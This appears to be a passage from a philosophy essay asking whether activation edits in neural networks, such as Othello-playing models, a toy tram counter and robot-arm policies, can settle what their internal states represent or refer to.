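The structure of the game distinguishes some corners from others. A1 and H8 lie on the diagonal with Black's first two discs, and A8 and H1 lie on the other diagonal, so A1 can't stand for A8 if Black has to move first. But nothing in the moves distinguishes A1 from H8. The other four symmetries swap the starting colours, so they fit only if we let White move first. An encoding in terms of "mine" and "yours" can't rule them out, because it doesn't record which colour the first player has.

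A lopsided training set could single out the intended interpretation. If no game in it opened at C5, only that interpretation would put the missing opening in the right place, because every rearrangement except the first moves C5. But we would already have to know that the missing opening was C5 and not one of its three counterparts.

Chawla and colleagues trained one network on standard Othello and on a scrambled version in which the same symbols referred to different squares, assigned at random. The vectors for the two versions had a similarity of only 0.03. After the best rotation, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random vectors. When the researchers fed in a standard game and rotated the activations at any layer but the last, the network predicted the corresponding moves of the scrambled game almost perfectly.

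So the network had learned the same structure twice, under two conventions about what its symbols stand for. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) counts the convention that assigns a square to each move symbol among the "bridge principles" that connect the network's internal model to the game. Keeping the usual convention rules out the half turn, because "C5" then can't stand for F4, but the edits play no part in ruling it out.

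Yuan and Søgaard (2025) draw a stronger conclusion in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello and aligned the models' activations without telling the alignment method which activations belonged together, reaching similarities between 73% and 97%. In their view, a model trained only on moves can identify the right positions on a board, which is a counterexample to the claim that such models can't solve the problem of how symbols get their meaning. But their similarity scores compare the models with one another, not with a board. They also ask whether the models learn the layout "up to isomorphism", but rotating the board by a half turn gives an equally good isomorphism.

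Descriptions of the edits need the same caution. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), pushing an activation towards the vector for the current player can "make the model represent that tile as occupied by the current player". The experiments are good evidence for the part about the current player, but they do not establish which tile the model represents. That part of the description comes from the usual reading of the symbols.

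### Harding's test for misrepresentation

Harding's three criteria for representation are information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation, and each has a test. The test for information requires a probe that can predict the property on inputs it was not trained on. The other two tests involve editing the network's activations.

To test for use, researchers ablate the information. Let h be the activation, a(h) the edited activation, and g a probe that gives a probability for each possible value of the property. The edit must make the probe less certain:

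H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)),

where H measures uncertainty. This has to hold for every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the way the rest of the network reads the information, and probes for other properties should give nearly the same answers as before. The output must then get worse in the expected way. If a model continues "the man with the children" with "is", the edit should make "is" and "are" about equally likely. A shift from "is" to "was" would not count, because it has nothing to do with number.

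To test for misrepresentation, researchers correct the information. If p is the true answer and D measures how far a probe's answer is from it, the edit must satisfy

D(p, g(a(h))) < D(p, g(h)),

again for every such probe and without disturbing other properties. If the output then improves in the expected way, the original state misrepresented the property. In Harding's example, BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. If so, changing the record from "verb" to "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

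No experiment can check every probe or every other property, so Harding treats these conditions as ideals to approximate. They are still useful for judging other methods. For instance, copying in an activation from a sentence in which "waltzes" is clearly a noun would count as a correction only if we already knew that the model had represented that sentence correctly.

The Othello edits instead replace a correct record of the board with an incorrect one, and the network's moves become worse for the actual game. This shows that the network could be wrong about the board, if its states are about the board at all. Harding's test starts with mistakes the network makes on its own and checks whether correcting a record would fix them.

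The correction needs a true answer, so researchers have to choose the property before running the test. This makes the test less independent than it looks, but not circular. If BERT rejects the sentence for a reason unrelated to nouns and verbs, the correction will make no difference and the proposed explanation will fail. The test can therefore refute a claim about content, but it can't distinguish between contents that call for the same correction. If the network has the wrong record for D4, the edit that corrects it also corrects the record for E5 on the reading that rotates the board by half a turn, and the moves improve equally on both readings.

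Whether an edit corrects an internal state can depend on what we assume the state represents. Some sequences of moves are legal in both standard Othello and DelFlank but lead to different boards. On long sequences of this kind, Chawla and colleagues' probes recovered the standard board from the fifth layer with about 99% accuracy, but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Adding a vector for DelFlank in the second layer raised accuracy on the DelFlank board to 77% and shifted the network's predictions towards moves legal in DelFlank.

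This edit partly corrected a misrepresentation if the players were playing DelFlank, but it made a correct representation of the board worse if they were playing standard Othello. The moves, the activations and the effect of the edit are the same in both cases. To decide whether the output improved, we need to know which game the moves came from, and by assumption we can't tell that from the sequence.

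Harding deals with this by specifying the task in advance, including a measure of how good each output is, so what a state represents depends on the task. This is reasonable for explaining a model's errors on a benchmark, and Harding acknowledges that the criteria do little to settle which of several contents a state has. But the choice of task can settle that question regardless of the edit. An edit that stopped the frog from snapping at cardboard would be a correction if the frog's task is to catch food, but not if its task is to catch small moving objects.

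## Interventions and the relations that tie internal states to the world

Whether the frog's task is to catch food or small moving objects depends on how it and its ancestors have lived in ponds full of insects, and an edit to its brain doesn't change that. Lewis's reply to Putnam requires facts of this sort, because the relation between a state and a thing has to hold whether or not anyone has stated it. An edit is a real event, so it could be part of such a relation. It would then help to constitute the state's content, which would have been different without it. Otherwise, the edit might only give us evidence about content the state has for other reasons, or it might have no bearing on the content at all.

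David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that many theories of content rely on information, use or both, as Harding's first two criteria do. On an information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those of training. Edits provide evidence about how a state is used. If strengthening a unit makes a system talk about cats or seek them out, Chalmers counts this as some evidence that the unit represents cats. He reports a widespread view that neither kind of principle is a complete theory on its own.

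Chalmers also notes that on the most popular theories, content depends partly on a system's surroundings. If that is right, edits can't settle content by themselves. Suppose we install copies of the tram network in two towns with identical rings of stops. Every edit has the same result in both, but if the states refer to stops at all, state 3 refers to a different stop in each town. Chalmers's alternative is "narrow content", which depends only on what is inside the system. State 3's narrow content might be "the third stop clockwise from the start". Both copies could share that content, but we would still have to explain what connects anything in the network to stops.

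### Causes and correlations

Suppose we fit the tram with a sensor that sends a C each time the wheels turn far enough forwards to reach the next stop, and an A each time they turn that far backwards. Market now regularly causes state 3, but winter and Abbey do not.

*How Neurons Mean* (Eliasmith, 2000) gives a precise version of this idea for brains. It defines a state's referent as the set of causes on which the state has the strongest statistical dependence, which can be measured by mutual information. Energy must also pass from the referent to the state, which excludes things that correlate with the state only because they share a cause with it.

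Eliasmith considers the objection that when we look at a dog, our brain state depends on the light reaching our eyes at least as strongly as on the dog. He answers that the state outlasts any particular photons. Another candidate for what the state refers to is the set of all photons that ever bounce off the dog into our eyes, but he prefers the dog because it is simpler and is also the source of the barking and the smell. We also go on to treat the thing we saw as possibly vicious, which photons can't be. These reasons are sensible, but the appeals to simplicity and to how we use the state go beyond statistical dependence.

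The tram shows why they have to. Suppose that at a randomly chosen moment there is a 10% chance that the wheels have slipped and left the count one stop ahead of the tram. If all four states are equally likely, the state carries 2 bits of information about how far the wheels have turned around the ring. About the tram's position it carries only

2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 1.53 bits.

The rule of strongest dependence implies that the state refers to the turning of the wheels. The state is never wrong about that, so its apparent mistake about the tram's position was not a mistake. This is Devitt's qua-problem, and it seems to me the most serious difficulty for causal accounts. Eliasmith could argue that the state refers to the position because of how the state is used, but then its causes alone would no longer determine its referent.

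On a causal account, a single edit does not help fix a state's content, because the edit is not one of the state's normal causes. But many states correlate with the tram's position, and an edit can show which of them the network uses. This evidence can still be ambiguous. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reports an argument that one editing method, which repeatedly removes whatever information about a property a linear probe can detect, can't distinguish the proposed content from a confounding one.

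### When the experimenter is the cause

Suppose an experimenter writes 3 into the register while the tram stands at Station. Neither Market nor the wheels caused the edited state, but it is better to treat it as having the content of its type. States of type 3 normally result from the tram's arriving at Market, so this one stands for Market too, much as a false alarm still means fire. A causal theorist could instead conclude that the edited state has no content, but then we couldn't describe the network as wrong about the tram after the edit.

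This answer requires a way to tell which causes are normal, and counting how often each occurs is not enough. If a laboratory ran a million edited trials on a network that had made only a thousand ordinary trips, experimenters would be the most frequent cause of state 3. "Normal" therefore has to mean something like "as in training" or "as in the use for which people built the network". Under this answer, edits can also become normal causes. If staff set a spare register to 1 by hand whenever it snowed, and the network came to rely on this, their edits would help make that state stand for snow.

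The answer also assumes that we know which states are of the same type. This is easy to tell for a register that holds one number. In larger networks, though, an edit can produce an activation that no input produces, such as (3, 2, 1) in Makelov and colleagues' three-neuron network. Such a state has no normal causes that could give it content. We could classify it with natural states that have the same effects, but then its content would depend partly on how the network uses it.

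Devitt's account of why reference matters applies only in part to edited states. He argues that a thought's referent helps explain both where the thought came from and what it leads to. State 3 can still help explain what the network does after an edit, but nothing at Market explains why the network was in that state.

### Moving the tram and editing the state

We can learn more by combining edits with changes to the tram's position. Suppose the tram has to return to Abbey every night. The driver reads the printed letter and drives anticlockwise, going no stops for p, one for q, two for r and three for s. This evening the tram is at Station and the network is in state 2. We either leave the tram there or move it along the track to Market, and then either leave the register alone or set it to 3.

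| | Register left alone | Register set to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tram stays at Station | State 2, prints r, tram goes back two stops to Abbey | State 3, prints s, tram goes back three stops to Market |
| Tram moved to Market | State 3, prints s, tram goes back three stops to Abbey | State 3, prints s, tram goes back three stops to Abbey |

The two cells in the left column differ only in where the tram is, and the state differs accordingly. This comparison involves no edit, but it bears on reference if reference depends on causes. Repeating it at every stop pairs each state with one stop, which rules out the rotations and the alphabetical pairing. It also counts against the seasons, since we can move the tram without changing the season.

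The top row compares an edited network with an unedited one while the tram stays where it is. The change from r to s shows what the register does inside the network, and we would get the same letters if there were no tram. The bottom row is a control, since writing a 3 over a 3 should change nothing.

In the right column, the register holds 3 and the network prints s wherever the tram is. So, at least in these conditions, the tram's position can affect the printed letter only through the register. Yet the tram gets home only from Market. Williams requires that a system's success depend on how well its internal states match the world. He calls this "success relevance" and points out that meeting it depends on facts about the system's environment and tasks. The right column is relevant to this requirement because the edit produces a mismatch between state and place that would otherwise occur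 only when the wheels slipped. A constant error that the driver's rule makes up for would explain nothing, although someone could still posit one and insist that state 3 stands for Abbey.

So an edit can provide evidence about reference if we also vary the world and observe whether the system succeeds there. The edit still can't separate the tram's position from the turning of its wheels. To separate them, we could lift the tram from Station to Market with a crane. The wheels would not turn, the network would stay in state 2, and the driver would go back two stops and end up at Bridge. Because the turning of the wheels changes the state, but the tram's success depends on its position, a theory based on causes and one based on success may assign different referents to the same state.

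### Robots that reach for moved objects

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, came close to this design with a real robot arm. The network that controlled it, π0.5, receives camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. They recorded activations while the arm put a soft toy in a bowl. Then they instructed it to stack blocks and copied the recorded activations, step by step, into two layers of the part that generates movements. The arm put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials. With the tasks reversed, it stacked the blocks in all 26 trials. The arm never performed the uninstructed task in 49 trials without copied activations, and did so once in 48 trials with random changes of the same size to the activations.

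Next, they moved the object from the recorded task 10 to 15 centimetres. With copied activations, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials and grasped the wrong block or empty air. Without the copied activations, it went to the new position.

Grant, Zhao and Wang conclude that the activations contain a motor program bound to fixed coordinates, not a concept of the task. "Motor program" seems a fair description of what the copied activations do, but the result is only weak evidence that they don't represent the object. The researchers overwrote these activations at every time step, late in the process that produces the movement, so the object's new position had little chance to affect the arm. The recorded state might have been an instruction to reach a certain place or a record that the object was there, and replaying either would send the arm to the old place. Similarly,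 the fact that the driver goes back three stops whenever the register holds 3 doesn't show that state 3 means "three stops" instead of "Market".

The evidence connecting the network's processing to the object comes from the trials without copied activations, where the movement followed the object. A more informative edit would change which object the network aims for while the network still got that object's location from the cameras. In simulation, the researchers found edits that restored the choice of goal when the instruction was missing, in four of the five kinds of network they tested. If the object were moved during such an edit and the arm went to the new position, we would have better evidence that the edited state stands for the object.

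Edits can also link a network's internal states to the world through a robot's movements, in a way they can't through printed letters. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) steered two vision-language-action networks, one of them on a physical arm. Grant, Zhao and Wang report that these edits changed the speed of movement and the height of lifts. An arm's speed does not depend on how we interpret the network's output. If a state reliably makes the arm move faster, that is some reason to treat the state as an instruction to speed up, although we can't learn from this which object the arm is moving towards.

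*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) varied the scene in a simulator to separate properties that usually occur together. A probe detected whether the robot was touching its target with 91.3% accuracy, but in ordinary runs, touching coincides with a particular stage of the task. The researchers therefore instantly moved the object to force early touches and slips, and the probe still scored well above chance.

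Activations that seemed to record the stage of the task turned out to depend on motion. When the researchers froze the arm while it was reaching, the decoded stage shifted towards "grasp", and the network output more commands to close the gripper. We could say that the network misrepresented the stage or that it correctly represented a lack of movement. As with the frog, knowing what the state is for would help us choose between these readings.

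### Functions acquired through training

Teleosemantics holds that content depends on function. In its classic form, a state gets its function through natural selection, but Williams explains that Shea's version also includes learning from feedback. A behaviour is successful if it produces the kind of outcome that helped to establish it. Frogs snap at small black flying things because in the past these were usually flies, or nutritious, so a frog that catches something else has failed.

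For a network, the relevant history is usually its training. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears about it for a while. During that time, a language model that still answers "Warsaw" gives a false answer but correctly predicts the word people are likely to write. Training on next-word prediction rewards only accurate prediction, so it may give the model's states functions that concern text instead of cities.

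Further training on human ratings can reward answers for being true or helpful. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that language models trained this way can have the causal and historical relations to the world that reference requires. They also argue that a body or additional senses would be neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They seem right about sufficiency, since a sensor on the tram wouldn't give the register a function if training never rewarded the network for using it.

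An ordinary edit is temporary and leaves the network's history and weights unchanged, so on this account it doesn't help determine what a state represents. It does give evidence that the state contributes to the behaviour that training reinforced. Chalmers describes a lasting change, in which researchers retrained one layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't name the Eiffel Tower when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called". If later feedback preserved a change like this because it worked, the change would become part of the history that gives the state its function.

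The classic objection to teleosemantics is Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person created by chance, with no history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) notes that Shea accepts that such a creature would at first have no settled content. Likewise, a network whose weights matched a trained network's by accident would pass all the same intervention tests but lack its contents. This is awkward if we think content explains what a network does now. But most networks have a history, and I think the harder problem is working out what that history selected for. Every time training rewarded "Warsaw", the word was both true and likely, so the history doesn't settle whether training selected for truth or likelihood.

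*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises the narrower difficulty that selection can give a state content only if the system already uses that state in an organised way. Interventions can help by showing that such use exists.

### Reference inherited from human words

A language model could also be connected to the world through the people whose words it learned. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine that Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano. He refers to Peano because of how other speakers have used the name, even though the only thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not refer to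 anyone.

Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that we can't rule out reference in language models just because the models receive only strings of symbols, since those strings have histories that connect them to things. A model's words inherit that connection if the model belongs to the relevant linguistic community, but they leave open whether it does. One worry is that speakers must intend to use words as their community does. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this can't require explicit thoughts about reference, because young children refer to things without them, but they allow that models may lack even the implicit intention.

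Edits have no bearing on this kind of reference. If the history of "China" connects it to China, we can't reinterpret it as referring to France, even if that would fit the steering results equally well. So the account could supply the contents of inputs and outputs, which Geiger and colleagues take for granted. It helps less with the tram network's C and A, because we invented them.

The main limitation of inheritance here is that it applies to words, and the vectors inside a language model are not words that anyone has used. To extend inheritance to these vectors, we need to know how they relate to the model's input and output words. Edits provide evidence only about that relation.

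### Natural relations and structural fit

A structural account can avoid Newman's objection by counting only natural relations, much as Lewis counts only eligible referents. "One step clockwise" is a plausible natural relation among the tram stops and "next in the alphabet" is not, so this restriction would exclude the alphabetical pairing without appealing to any sensor or training history.

On this account, interventions provide evidence about the network's side of the match between its internal structure and the world. But they don't constitute the match, because the network would have had the same structure if nobody had intervened on it.

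Natural relations are common. Both the rotations of the ring and the seasons pass this test, so even a perfect account of naturalness would leave state 3 with several possible referents. Appealing to the nightly return to Abbey would favour the stops over the seasons, but it would also add a condition about success to the structural account.

### Computation and explanation

None of these accounts treats an ordinary, one-off edit as part of what gives a state its content. Geiger and colleagues can accept this, because their claim is about how much a state's causal role explains once the inputs and outputs have contents. They also accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some alignment map makes interventions on the two match, even though this lets a network implement far too many algorithms. They regard this as a minimal notion of implementation and doubt that every true implementation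 claim is a good explanation.

They look to generalisation for a better explanation. Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs of shapes or faces are alike, and we explain this by an algorithm that checks each pair for sameness. Then we should also expect the child to succeed with arrows pointing up and down. If the child fails, the internal state we associated with B₂ represents at most sameness within some limited domain. So its content depends partly on what the child would do with new inputs, including after further learning.

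Geiger and colleagues apply similar reasoning to errors. If a network follows this algorithm except that it treats one pair of different items as the same, we would naturally say that it misrepresents that pair. This judgement depends on which algorithm we use to describe the network. A more complicated algorithm with an exception for that pair would fit the network perfectly, and on that description the network has made no mistake. To call it a mistake, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits slightly less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may predict more, or that a larger system may treat the output as an error and push the network towards correcting it.

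They also consider ruling out contrived algorithms by appealing to naturalness or to an independent account of content, but recognise that either would go beyond interventionism, which is concerned with manipulation and control. If we used content to choose the algorithm, we couldn't then derive that content from the algorithm without circularity. They prefer algorithms that generalise. This avoids the circularity but makes claims about representation depend on what we want to explain and predict.

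### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan thinks that content plays no part in explaining a cognitive ability. Heemskerk (2025) describes Egan's argument in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* in order to oppose it. For Egan, a complete explanation includes the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, how it computes it, and what its states normally correlate with in the environment. Calling a state a representation of a face is a "gloss" that helps readers see why the work matters. The state also correlates with face-like shapes and with two dots above a curved line, and researchers choose "face" because it suits their purposes.

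On Egan's view, three facts fully explain the tram network: it counts modulo 4, its sensor responds to the wheels, and turning the wheels usually moves the tram. Edits help establish the first fact, and moving the tram helps establish the other two. On this view, there is no further fact about what state 3 refers to, so there is no reference for interventions to fix.

Egan allows content into the theory only if scientists use it to distinguish one state from another and a natural relation determines it. She adds that a change in content would have to change the system itself. Heemskerk accepts these conditions and argues that content meets them in a 2017 study of monkeys by Chang and Tsao. Chang and Tsao described faces with 50 numbers, 25 for shape and 25 for other aspects of appearance such as skin texture. Some of the monkeys' cells responded mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance,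 but both kinds computed the same function, a dot product between the face's numbers and the cell's preferred direction. Heemskerk concludes that content distinguishes the two kinds.

Heemskerk limits content to what later parts of the brain can decode, rather than what researchers can, to meet the requirement of a natural relation. He then imagines that a sound replaces the shape information. The animal either can no longer recognise faces or has to recognise them in a different way, so the change in content makes a difference to the system.

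I find this reply only partly convincing. Egan's explanation already includes what each cell correlates with, so she can distinguish shape cells from appearance cells without saying that they represent anything. The emphasis on decoding is more useful because it gives edits a clear role in a realist theory. Chang and Tsao mainly showed what researchers could recover from the cells and proposed that the brain could do the same. In an artificial network, researchers can change only the information that a proposed decoder would use and see whether later layers respond.

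But Heemskerk's test favours general contents over particular referents. If temperature replaced position as the source of the Cs and As, the tram couldn't get home, so the system depends on its states tracking position. Moving the whole network to the identical ring in the other town would change which stop state 3 refers to, but the tram would still get home just as often and in the same way.
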